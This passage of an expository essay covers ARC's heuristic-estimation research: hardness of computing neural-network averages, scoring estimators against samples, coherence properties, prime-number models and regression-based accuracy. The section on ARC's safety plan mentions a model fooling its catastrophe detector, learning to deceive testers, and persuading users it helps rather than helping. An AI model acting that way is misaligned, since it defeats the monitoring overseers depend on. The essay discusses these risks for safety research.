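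Small neural networks are enough for this. If true is written as +1 and false as −1, the sum a + b − c is −3 when the clause "a or b or not c" fails and at least −1 when it holds. A neuron that returns 1 when the sum is above −2 tests the clause. Suppose a network has one such neuron for every clause and an output neuron that returns 1 only if all of them do. Its expected output is then the share of assignments that solve the formula. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves a related result for binarized networks with a single hidden layer. Marzari and colleagues showed that counting a network's unsafe inputs is exactly as hard as #3-SAT.

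Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the exact average output over uniformly random input bits is #P-hard even for a single neuron. Their neuron computes a weighted sum z of its input bits and returns 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in logistic regression. The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

They also list models whose averages are easy to compute when the inputs are independent. For a linear model, one enters the average value of each input. In a decision tree, each set of inputs follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf, so the average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it.

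#P-hardness concerns exact answers and the worst cases in a class. It leaves open that a particular network has an easy average, and it says little about approximations. Ten thousand random runs estimate the average of any 0-or-1 function with a standard error of at most 0.005, however hard it is to compute exactly. They can't distinguish an average of 0 from one of 2^−256, though.

None of these hardness results relies on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which was refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. #P-hardness compares the difficulty of problems with each other, and we only need to assume that P and NP differ to conclude that no fast method exists.

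The refutation bears on exact averages in another way, because OpenAI's algorithm also counts solutions, as Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts them too, so both compute the exact expected output of a 3-SAT formula in less than exponential time. But OpenAI's bound on the running time, roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n), still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't conflict with #P-hardness.

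The algorithm is also no help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store. Applying it to a network would be harder still, because the usual way to rewrite a circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with 256 input bits and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables. Fortnow similarly pointed out that the algorithm brings no improvement on other problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

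### Scoring against a large sample

When listing and formulas both fail, the reference value has to come from a very large random sample, which has an error of its own. Call the true expected output y, the estimate G and the average of N random outputs R. The sample misses the truth by e = R − y. The measured squared error is then

(G − R)² = (G − y)² − 2(G − y)e + e²

Over many possible samples, e averages 0, and e² averages σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single output. If G did not use the same sample, the middle term disappears on average:

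average measured error = (G − y)² + σ²/N

A perfect estimate would therefore still appear to have a squared error of σ²/N, which is 10^−6 for σ = 1 and a million samples. An estimate with a true squared error of 10^−8 would score 1.01 × 10^−6 on average, almost the same as a perfect one. Keeping the reference from adding more than 1% to an error of 10^−8 would take 10^10 samples.

The sample also gives an estimate of σ², so one can subtract the excess. One can also draw two separate reference samples, with averages R₁ and R₂, and compute (G − R₁)(G − R₂). Because the two sampling errors are independent, the expected value of this product is exactly (G − y)². Individual results still vary and can be negative, so both corrections work best when averaged over many networks.

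The condition that G did not use the same sample matters because the reference sample's own average, if submitted as an estimate, would score a perfect 0, although its true squared error is σ²/N on average.

The function and the input distribution define the expected output before anyone draws a sample, so it is not circular to judge a rival of sampling by sampling. By the law of large numbers, the average of N sampled outputs approaches the expected output as N grows, provided that the expected output exists. If the outputs have a finite standard deviation σ, the sample average has at most a 1% chance of missing by more than ten standard errors (10σ/√N), whatever their distribution. Where a formula for the expected output exists, we can check the sample average against it. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the formula gives 0.3989, and the average of a million draws should match this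 with a standard error of about 0.0006.

This guarantee is less useful when nobody knows σ. Suppose a function returns a billion on one input in a billion and 0 on all others, so that its average is 1. A million runs will almost certainly return only zeros. The estimated average and its estimated standard error would then both be 0, while the true standard error is about 32. If outputs are between 0 and 1, the true standard error of a million runs is at most 0.0005, because σ is at most 1/2. But a reference can still miss rare failures, and an estimate that correctly includes them would then look too high.

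### What people still have to choose

In ARC's plan for safer AI, call the model M, the catastrophe detector C and the input distribution D. The target is

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

ARC suggests building the detector C from copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. Once M, C and D are fixed, the target is a single number, the probability that C returns 1. This need not equal the probability of a catastrophe. ARC warns that a model smarter than the detector might find ways to fool it.

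Suppose that one output in a thousand is catastrophic. The detector misses nine out of ten of these and raises a false alarm on one harmless output in ten thousand. Its expected output is

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002

An estimate of 0.0002 would earn a perfect score, while an estimate of 0.001, the actual rate of catastrophes, would count as five times too high. More samples or a better estimator would not fix this, because the mistake is in C. ARC hopes to add a second detector that raises an alarm when C returns 0 for an unusual reason. Michael Winer of ARC concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

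Someone also has to choose which quantity to average. A detector that returns only 0 or 1 counts a large catastrophe the same as a small one, so it can rank a model with one very large failure as safer than a model with several small ones. If the detector returned the number of people harmed instead, the ranking could reverse, and both rankings would be correct for the quantity averaged.

The inputs raise a similar problem. ARC wants to search for the distribution D on which the model does worst, while training the model to do better on D. D may include inputs that nobody can produce. ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that ARC assumes is too large for anyone to factor. The model's expected output on such inputs is well defined, but nobody can estimate it by sampling.

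For ordinary use, the relevant inputs are the ones people will actually send, which we know only through examples. Winer remarks that analyzing a model cannot determine how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. The mix can greatly affect a model's overall error rate. If a model errs on 2% of homework questions and 10% of relationship questions, its error rate is 4.4% when 70% of requests are about homework and the rest are about relationships, and 7.6% when those shares are reversed. Winer accepts samples as evidence about users but distrusts them as evidence about a model's behavior. Training has optimized the model to look good, and it may have learned to deceive its testers, but nobody has optimized users' requests to look good unless someone has tampered with the data.

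Examples alone don't determine a distribution, so Winer thinks one probably needs some prior assumption about its form. In his simplest case, the inputs are normally distributed with a known variance and an unknown mean. One estimates the mean from T examples, then calculates the function's expected output under the normal distribution with that mean. Winer notes that the squared error shrinks like 1/T, as it does when one averages the function's outputs on the T examples, but is smaller by a constant factor.

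The ReLU formula lets us check this for inputs with variance 1 and true mean 0. A small error in the estimated mean changes the calculated output by half as much, so the squared error is about 0.25/T. The variance of a single ReLU output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), so averaging the outputs gives a squared error of about 0.34/T. The calculation's squared error is therefore roughly a quarter smaller, as long as the assumption about the inputs is true. If the inputs are instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, their mean and variance are the same, but the true expected output is 0.5. With more examples, the average of the outputs would approach 0.5, but the calculation would approach 0.399.

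One can avoid the assumption by defining the inputs artificially. ARC suggests attaching a generative model that turns random noise into pictures of animals to the front of an image classifier. The input distribution is then random noise, and the combined function has an exact expected output. But this output is an average over the pictures the generative model makes, which may differ from the photographs people take.

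The largest choice is what counts as good behavior. Winer writes that ARC's plan needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical, but it has to exist. He adds that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well, despite centuries of attempts. The approaches he considers most promising defer to people's later judgment, such as what a user would conclude after learning more. The score would then have to distinguish an AI that makes the world better from one that merely persuades the user that it has. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

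## Judging estimates by arguments people already accept

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked that a heuristic estimator give estimates consistent with one another and accept the informal arguments that mathematicians already find convincing, without also accepting bad ones. They did not make agreement with the exact average output the test, although a fixed computation has one.

### Six coherence properties

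In the following list, Π stands for any collection of arguments, X and Y are quantities, and a, b and c are constants.

1. *Constant expectations.* G(c | Π) = c.
2. *Linearity.* G(aX + bY | Π) = a · G(X | Π) + b · G(Y | Π).
3. *Respect for proofs.* If there is a proof that X ≥ 0, there is also an argument π\* such that G(X | π\*, Π) ≥ 0, whatever else Π contains.
4. *Independence of irrelevant arguments.* If π\* is irrelevant to X, then G(X | π\*, Π) = G(X | Π).
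5. *Invariance to repetition and rearrangement.* If {π₁, …, πₙ} and {π′₁, …, π′ₘ} are the same set, then G(X | π₁, …, πₙ) = G(X | π′₁, …, π′ₘ).
6. *Presumption of independence.* If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

Properties 4 and 6 are informal because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

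The properties rule out some estimators. Suppose G uses only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB lies between 0 and 1, so G estimates it at 1/2. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products always add up to 1, but G's estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity. A sensible estimator would give each product 1/4.

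The best candidate in the 2022 paper, an early version of cumulant propagation, has a similar defect. It often estimates that a circuit returns 1 with a probability below 0 or above 1.

None of the six properties compares an estimate with the true value, so an estimator could satisfy all six and still be far off wherever nobody has a proof. Christiano and colleagues considered a seventh property, that no argument could make an estimate worse, but left it out because a valid argument can do so by chance.

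### Reproducing accepted arguments

The second requirement is meant to connect the estimator to good mathematical practice. A test case is a triple (X, μ, π̃), where X is a quantity and π̃ is an informal argument that its value is about μ. For example, X could be the number of twin prime pairs below 2^256. The usual argument gives an estimate of about 4.9 × 10^72, which nobody could check by counting.

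To pass, the estimator must first reproduce the answer. Someone translates π̃ into a formal argument π, and G(X | π) should equal μ. It must also keep to that answer when an adversary adds misleading arguments. Christiano and colleagues combine the two demands in one condition:

there is a π such that G(X | π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set {π₁, …, πₙ} that contains π

The allowed gap between the estimate and μ depends on the problem. For the chance that SHA-256 outputs 256 zeros, arguments that shift the estimate by around 2^−256 are easy to find, but one that shifted it by 2^−128 would be a major discovery in cryptography.

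An estimator could pass a test on any finite list of triples by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private test set, so that they could judge proposals on examples the designers had not seen. They expected the problem to be hard even within number theory. They thought every fully precise estimator that existed would also accept *spurious* arguments, meaning bad arguments for wrong conclusions.

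But they had no definition of a spurious argument. Instead, they chose cases in which a large revision of μ would astonish experts, and assumed that any argument producing one was probably spurious. So people judge which informal arguments are convincing enough to include, and which further arguments an estimator should resist depends on what would surprise them. The condition does not use the true value of X, even when it is known.

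This is close to how researchers used Lifschitz's benchmark problems to test theories of default reasoning. The triples are a stricter test because they include the reasoning behind each answer, they expose the estimator to hostile arguments, and a private set makes it harder to design a theory around the examples. But the answers still come from specialists' judgment. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not rule out their own bias.

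They trust such arguments partly because of the arguments' track record. They compare themselves to *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually learn which methods predict well. Anyone can check that record in number theory by counting, unlike in the stories about Tweety and the loaded gun.

### Counting twin primes

The simplest estimate of the number of twin prime pairs below N is N/(ln N)². This estimate doubles once we account for x + 2 being odd whenever x is odd. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, derives a similar correction for every odd prime.

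For an odd prime p, two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of p with probability (1 − 1/p)². For x and x + 2 to do so, x must avoid two of the p possible remainders, which has probability 1 − 2/p. The correction factor is

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)²

The correction factor is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. Multiplying the factors for all odd primes gives the *twin prime constant*, about 0.6602, and including the factor of 2 for p = 2 gives 1.3203. For the pairs x and x + 1, the same method gives a correction factor of 0 at p = 2, since one of the two numbers is always even.

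Another improvement accounts for smaller numbers being prime more often. The formula N/(ln N)² uses the density of primes near N for the whole range. Adding up the density at each point t instead replaces N/(ln N)² with the integral of 1/(ln t)² from 2 to N. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured the resulting formula in the 1920s using a quite different argument. The reference page *Twin Primes* gives the counts and the integral formula's values in this table; the other two columns follow from the formulas above.

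| N | Pairs counted | N/(ln N)² | 1.3203 × N/(ln N)² | 1.3203 × integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 8,169 | 5,239 | 6,917 | 8,248 |
| 10^8 | 440,312 | 294,706 | 389,107 | 440,368 |
| 10^10 | 27,412,679 | 18,861,170 | 24,902,848 | 27,411,417 |

At 10^10, the uncorrected estimate is 31% too low, while the integral formula is off by less than 0.005%. The formula came from an argument and was not fitted to the counts it matches so closely. No comparable check was available for the Nixon problem.

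The count divided by N/(ln N)² falls from 1.56 at 10^6 to 1.45 at 10^10 and 1.39 at 10^18, where OEIS's *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* gives 808,675,888,577,436 pairs. These ratios might be approaching 1.32 or 1, and if the limit is 1, the uncorrected formula is right in the long run. Dividing the count by the integral alone is far more informative, since it gives 1.308, 1.3202 and 1.3204 for the three rows of the table.

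Small counts are much less useful. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected formula gives an estimate of about 1.6 pairs, but there are four, beginning with 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs occurred at random at the expected rate, there would be four or more about 7% of the time. Christiano and colleagues distinguish chance errors like this from errors caused by overlooking a connection.

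No finite count can prove what happens in the limit. Pintz noted that almost everyone believes the uncorrected formula is wrong but nobody can disprove it. Nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. In September 2026, OpenAI's Weijie Su used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The previous record, 246, had stood for twelve years. But Su said in an interview (韩, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, 2026) that a proof for a difference of 2 was still far away.

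Sometimes counting shows that an argument is missing. Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4, and there seems to be no reason to favor either. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that remainder 3 is slightly more common. Below 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Mathematicians eventually explained that primes and powers of primes *together* should split evenly. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves have to leave remainder 3 more often.

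This explanation can be derived from a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Christiano and colleagues discussed it. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a smooth estimate. Levent Alpöge proved both in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is a 17-million-line library in the proof language Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof of the original hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his checks of the generalized version succeeded.

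Christiano and colleagues expect that people can find an explanation for most such regularities. If they are right, a persistent mismatch between an estimate and a count is a reason to look for the missing argument.

### Cubes that never add up to a cube

Are there positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³? An estimate much like the one for twin primes gives the wrong answer. Fix a and let b be at most a, so that the sum a³ + b³ lies above a³ and no higher than 2a³. Of the a³ whole numbers in this range, a have the form a³ + b³. About 0.26a are cubes, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is

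a³ × (a/a³) × (0.26a/a³) = 0.26/a

The sum of this over all a grows without limit, but only logarithmically. If different values of a are independent too, a solution exists with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues expect about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million.

A search up to a million finds no solutions. By the same reasoning, the probability of finding none was about e^−3, or 5%, so the search alone is only weak evidence against the estimate. A centuries-old proof that there are no solutions of any size is decisive evidence against it.

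Solutions for different values of a turn out to be closely connected. Write A for a³ and B for b³. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³

Any solution therefore produces another one, whose numbers have roughly nine times as many digits. Christiano and colleagues add that, with much more careful work, one can show that every large solution arises in this way from a smaller one. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimate counted each new value of a as another chance of success, but once small solutions have been ruled out, the probability drops from 1 to 0.

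Before anyone knew of the identity, little would have distinguished this argument from a correct one. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The same kind of estimate implies that solutions are rare but infinitely numerous, and this time it was Euler who was wrong. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴

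These examples show a risk in the triples test. If someone had included the equation for cubes with μ = 1, an estimator that properly accounted for the identity would have moved to 0 and failed, while one that ignored it would have passed. Christiano and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing only cases in which they consider a large revision very unlikely, so the test's reliability depends on that judgment.

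It can also be unclear which value of μ to write down. For a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the first estimate of the chance that a solution exists is 2.8%. Christiano and colleagues then refine it:

- Checking a = 6 turns up no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so only numbers without a common factor count as new chances. That lowers it to 1.4%.
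- Sums and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
- Fourth powers leave only the remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

All four refinements are reasonable, but the last two move the estimate away from the truth, since no solution exists. Checking more small cases would soon bring the probability down to about 0.01%. The μ in a triple for this problem would depend on how many of these refinements its author had thought of.

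### A model that experts trusted for fifty years

One can replace the primes with a random set and study that set, rather than arguing about each problem separately. In the model Harald Cramér published in 1936, each whole number n from 3 upwards joins the set with probability 1/ln n, independently of all others. A statement that holds for such a set with probability 1 becomes a conjecture about the primes.

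Some of these conjectures are plainly false. Half of Cramér's random "primes" are even, and the model gives the uncorrected formula for twin primes. Mathematicians knew this and used the model only where divisibility by small primes seemed not to matter, such as for counting the primes in an interval. Pintz writes that for fifty years they generally believed the model was right when applied to suitable problems.

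The density of primes near x is about 1/ln x, so an interval of length (ln x)^λ starting at x should contain about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes. In Cramér's model this holds for every λ above 2, with an error that becomes negligible as x grows. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this fails for the actual primes. For every such λ, there are intervals arbitrarily far out that contain too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others that contain too few.

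Small primes are again the cause. Let P be the product of all primes up to some number z. Whether a number has a prime factor of at most z depends only on its remainder when divided by P, so the numbers without such a factor, which are the candidates for primality above z, form a pattern that repeats every P steps. For z = 5, P is 30, and the five numbers from 30k + 2 to 30k + 6 are always divisible by 2, 3 or 5. For larger z, intervals of length z^λ that start at a multiple of P contain more or fewer candidates than average, depending on λ. P is roughly e^z, so such intervals appear at values of x whose logarithm is only a little larger than z, where their length is close to (ln x)^λ. Maier showed that the surplus or shortage of candidates carries over to the primes, which independent coins cannot reproduce.

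Counting primes in randomly chosen intervals would probably not have exposed the problem. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) reports that Atle Selberg, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, had shown that the usual density is right for almost all intervals substantially longer than (ln x)². Maier's exceptions are extremely rare, and he found them through theory.

Someone compiling triples in 1984 could easily have included Cramér's prediction for intervals, since experts would have been very surprised if it were revised. Pintz calls Maier's theorem a great surprise. Maier's argument would then have counted as spurious under the condition Christiano and colleagues proposed.

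Pintz found another fault in the model, which affects the count of all primes up to x. If each prime is weighted by its logarithm, the model implies a typical error of about √(x ln x) in the total. Cramér himself showed in 1920 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the typical error for the real primes is only about √x, so they are more regular than the model implies. If the hypothesis is false, their errors are sometimes too large for the model. The model is therefore wrong in either case.

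### Deciding when a model applies

Andrew Granville fixed much of the problem by first removing all numbers with a small prime factor, then tossing coins with suitably adjusted odds to decide which of the rest count as prime. His version reproduces the twin prime constant and Maier's irregularities, but it still has the fault that Pintz found. Pintz proved that no model with independent coin tosses can remove this fault unless nearly all the numbers it allows to be prime really are prime.

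Someone has to decide which facts about the primes to build into a random model of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person who can add any true property of the primes, and treat them as random in all other respects, can reach any conclusion. They wanted an estimator that would derive the legitimate corrections from simpler principles, but they had no rule for distinguishing legitimate corrections from contrived ones.

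Hardy and Littlewood had met a simpler form of this difficulty. A number n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. If divisibility by different primes is treated as independent, multiplying the factors 1 − 1/p for these primes gives a probability of about 1.12/ln n. But n is also prime if no smaller prime divides it, and multiplying the factors for all primes below n gives half as much, 0.56/ln n. For numbers near a million, the two estimates are 8.1% and 4.1%, while the correct density is 7.2%. Both calculations start from a true statement and presume independence in the same way. Hardy and Littlewood concluded that probability "is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics". In their own random model, Banks and colleagues use only primes up to about n^0.56, a limit they chose because it reproduces the known density.

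Here the known density at least shows that both answers are wrong. For the largest gaps between consecutive primes, the available data help less. Cramér's model implies that the largest gap below x is about (ln x)², while Granville's implies at least 1.12 × (ln x)². Banks and colleagues report that, among primes up to 10^18, the largest gap relative to (ln x)² is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. Cramér's formula gives 1,230 there, and Granville's gives at least 1,381. A third formula, ln x · (ln x − ln ln x), gives 1,105 and fits the data best, although it agrees with Cramér's in the limit.

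The counts therefore fit the model with the known defects better. Banks and colleagues still side with Granville's lower bound, because his model and theirs account for small primes and because all these formulas describe limiting behavior that may not be visible by 10^18. Their judgment is reasonable, but in 2019 nobody could prove either formula. The Riemann hypothesis would not settle which is right, since it only limits gaps below x to some constant times √x · ln x, which is vastly larger than either formula gives.

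The opposite question, how many primes a short interval can contain, is no easier to settle. In *Primes in short intervals*, Granville and Lumley (2020) derived conjectures from a modified version of Cramér's model and compared them with the available counts. The data "somewhat supports" the conjectures, they found, but leaves room for changing them.

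## Defining a good estimator by its average error

A standard based on accepted arguments can repeat the mistakes of the experts who accept them, as Maier's theorem showed. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a formal property instead. One version of this property compares estimates with true values.

The work started from an informal idea called the *principle of unpredictable errors*, which says that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning. Someone who estimates a sum at 90 but expects further calculation to raise the estimate to 95 on average should say 95 now.

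The principle explains why the first step in ARC's sum of twenty digits was reasonable. Before anyone calculates √101, its sixth digit is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. The next estimate will be 85.5 plus that digit, and the ten possible results average 90, the current estimate. The estimate rose to 90.5, away from the true sum, but nobody could have predicted the direction beforehand.

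In its simplest formal version, the principle requires that for every quantity Y and argument π,

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

If G is linear, this means that G(G(Y | π) | π) = G(Y | π), so G has to estimate its own output correctly. A heuristic estimator might not do this, because G(Y | π) is a mathematical expression that contains the whole program for G, and the estimator doesn't have to evaluate every expression it receives. Christiano and colleagues require it to return 2 for the constant 2, but not necessarily 4 for the expression 2 · 2.

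### Estimates of estimates

Two stronger properties extend this to sets of arguments. *Iterated estimation* requires that, for every Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ ⊆ Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Here Π′ is the arguments the estimator has now, and Π is the arguments it might have later. After it receives the calculation of √101, its best guess at the estimate it would give after also receiving the calculation of √102 should be 90.5. The later estimate is 90, but finding that out requires the second calculation, and G is only supposed to use the arguments it has received.

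*Error orthogonality* requires that, for all X and Y and all sets with Π₁ ⊆ Π and Π₂ ⊆ Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of another quantity X, using only information that was available for estimating Y. If their product had a nonzero expected value, one could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X.

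Let Y be the sum of digits again, and let X be the sixth digit of √101. An estimate of 90 for Y, made without calculating any digits, tends to be too low when X is high. If the digits are independent, the expected product of X and the error is 8.25, the variance of a random digit. Error orthogonality permits this because the estimate of Y did not use the calculation that reveals X. Once Π includes that calculation, the estimate of Y takes the digit into account. The remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits, and X does not help predict it.

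Both properties are attractive but hard to use. G could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), which would not constrain its other estimates. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs, two of the six coherence properties from 2022. Even the simplest equation that follows from either new property includes G's own code, so a designer cannot use either one to determine what G should return for a simple input.

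### Replacing the estimator's opinion with the truth

To avoid these problems, Christiano and colleagues replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over a distribution D of expressions. D is an *instance distribution*, meaning a distribution over the problems used to score an estimator, not over the inputs to one fixed computation.

Let f be an estimator and let X be a *predictor*, a number that one can calculate for each expression Y. Then f is *X-accurate* over D if

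E_{Y∼D}[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

In this formula, Y is the true value of the expression. When X = 1, the condition is that the errors average zero. We call f *self-accurate* if it is f-accurate, and *S-multiaccurate* if it is X-accurate for every X in a set S. The term "multiaccurate" comes from research on algorithmic fairness.

The new conditions correspond closely to the old ones:

| The estimator assesses its own errors | True values determine the errors |
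|---|---|
| Iterated estimation: G(G(Y \| Π) \| Π′) = G(Y \| Π′) | 1-accuracy: E_D[Y − G(Y \| Π)] = 0 |
| Error orthogonality: G((Y − G(Y \| Π)) · G(X \| Π₁) \| Π₂) = 0 | Self-accuracy: E_D[(Y − G(Y \| Π)) · G(Y \| Π′)] = 0 |

Suppose every expression has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator f = 3c₂ omits the first term. Its error is 2c₁, which averages zero, so f is 1-accurate. The error is also uncorrelated with 3c₂, so f is self-accurate. But f is not c₁-accurate, because E[2c₁ · c₁] = 2. Adding 2c₁ to f would make it equal the expression exactly.

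An estimator that always returns 0 would also be 1-accurate and self-accurate here. The standard is demanding only when the set of predictors is rich. ARC's research update on the paper describes this as a completeness condition, in which the estimator must be able to use each predictor and combine them sensibly, whereas iterated estimation and error orthogonality mainly require consistency.

Accuracy is closely related to linear regression. Among all estimators f + cX, the one with the smallest mean squared error has

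c = E_D[(Y − f)X] / E_D[X²]

An estimator f is X-accurate if and only if adding a multiple of X to it cannot reduce its mean squared error. Ordinary least squares regression finds the linear combination of predictors with the smallest mean squared error. The result is accurate with respect to every predictor, and it is also self-accurate because it is a linear combination of them. Statisticians usually estimate the weights from data, but here the weights have to be exact.

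To apply this to G, Christiano and colleagues treat an argument as a program that runs on whichever expression Y comes up. A set of arguments Π_X makes G X-accurate if

E_{Y∼D}[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0 for every Π that contains Π_X

G is X-accurate if there is a short Π_X that does this. "Short" means that the extra computation takes at most polynomially longer than computing X, which rules out arguments that simply compute Y. Regression suggests a general method, which is to produce a separate estimate from each argument and combine the estimates with regression weights. It is unclear whether anyone can calculate these weights.

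### Multiplying normal variables

The first test problem is to estimate the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0, given the covariance of each pair. It represents the hard part of estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

For four variables, with Σᵢⱼ for the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ, a theorem of Leon Isserlis gives

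E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. The general formula has the same form (for odd n the answer is 0), but the number of pairings grows quickly, reaching 654,729,075 for twenty variables.

A natural heuristic argument adds up only some of the terms. This can take little computation even when it includes many terms. For example, if we split twenty variables into five groups of four and pair variables only within groups, we get 3⁵ = 243 pairings, but we can compute their total by multiplying five sums of three terms each.

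Now suppose that two arguments each give such a partial sum. Call the three terms for n = 4 a, b and c, and let the arguments supply

X₁ = a + b and X₂ = b + c

Adding X₁ and X₂ would count b twice. For the instance distribution, Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance independently from the standard normal distribution. The three terms then have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the expected product of two partial sums is simply the number of terms they share. The regression weights w₁ and w₂ have to satisfy

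2w₁ + w₂ = 2

w₁ + 2w₂ = 2

Both weights are therefore 2/3. The error of the combined estimate is (a − b + c)/3, which is uncorrelated with both X₁ and X₂, as accuracy requires. If all four variables are the same standard normal Z, then a, b and c are each 1. The combined estimate is then 2/3 × 4, or about 2.67, while the true answer is E[Z⁴] = 3.

The weights depend on how many terms the partial sums share. If each contains s terms and they share k, both weights are s/(s + k), so anyone who can calculate the weights can also calculate k. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, even with only two partial sums that are each easy to compute, so the weights are hard to calculate when n is large.

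The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into two sets of pairings. The first contains one pairing for each way of setting the variables to true or false. The second contains pairings that make every clause true but may give the same variable different values in different clauses. A pairing belongs to both sets exactly when it represents a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula, so the number of pairings in both sets equals the number of solutions.

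This rules out a fast method for the exact linear combination, unless P = NP. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that nonlinear combinations are no easier. Approximate weights can sometimes be found by drawing random pairings from one set, checking how many belong to the other, and running the regression with the estimated overlaps. The number of draws that guarantees approximate accuracy depends on how nearly redundant the partial sums are, and it can grow exponentially with n. Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, a modified version, would avoid this but might lose approximate self-accuracy. They left open whether some other algorithm could avoid it without that loss.

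### The permanent of a two-by-two matrix

In the second test problem, the exact weights are easy to find, but the resulting estimator behaves badly. The *permanent* of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. The formula is the same as the determinant's without the minus signs, but computing the permanent is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1.

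There are n! such products, so the permanent is n! times their average. The presumption of independence gives three ways to estimate that average:

- The row estimate picks one entry at random from each row and ignores the requirement that the columns differ. For n = 2 it is (a + b)(c + d)/2.
- The column estimate does the reverse and gives (a + c)(b + d)/2.
- The matrix estimate picks n entries from anywhere, which gives (a + b + c + d)²/8.

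Christiano and colleagues combine these by regression over matrices whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. For n = 2, the regression works out to

row estimate + column estimate − matrix estimate + 1/2

They also consider a different combination for matrices without negative entries:

row estimate × column estimate / matrix estimate

This estimator multiplies the matrix estimate by one factor that corrects for the rows and another that corrects for the columns. It also follows from presuming that the row and column effects that remain after accounting for the matrix estimate are independent.

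| Rows of the matrix | Permanent | Row estimate | Column estimate | Matrix estimate | Regression | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10.08 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
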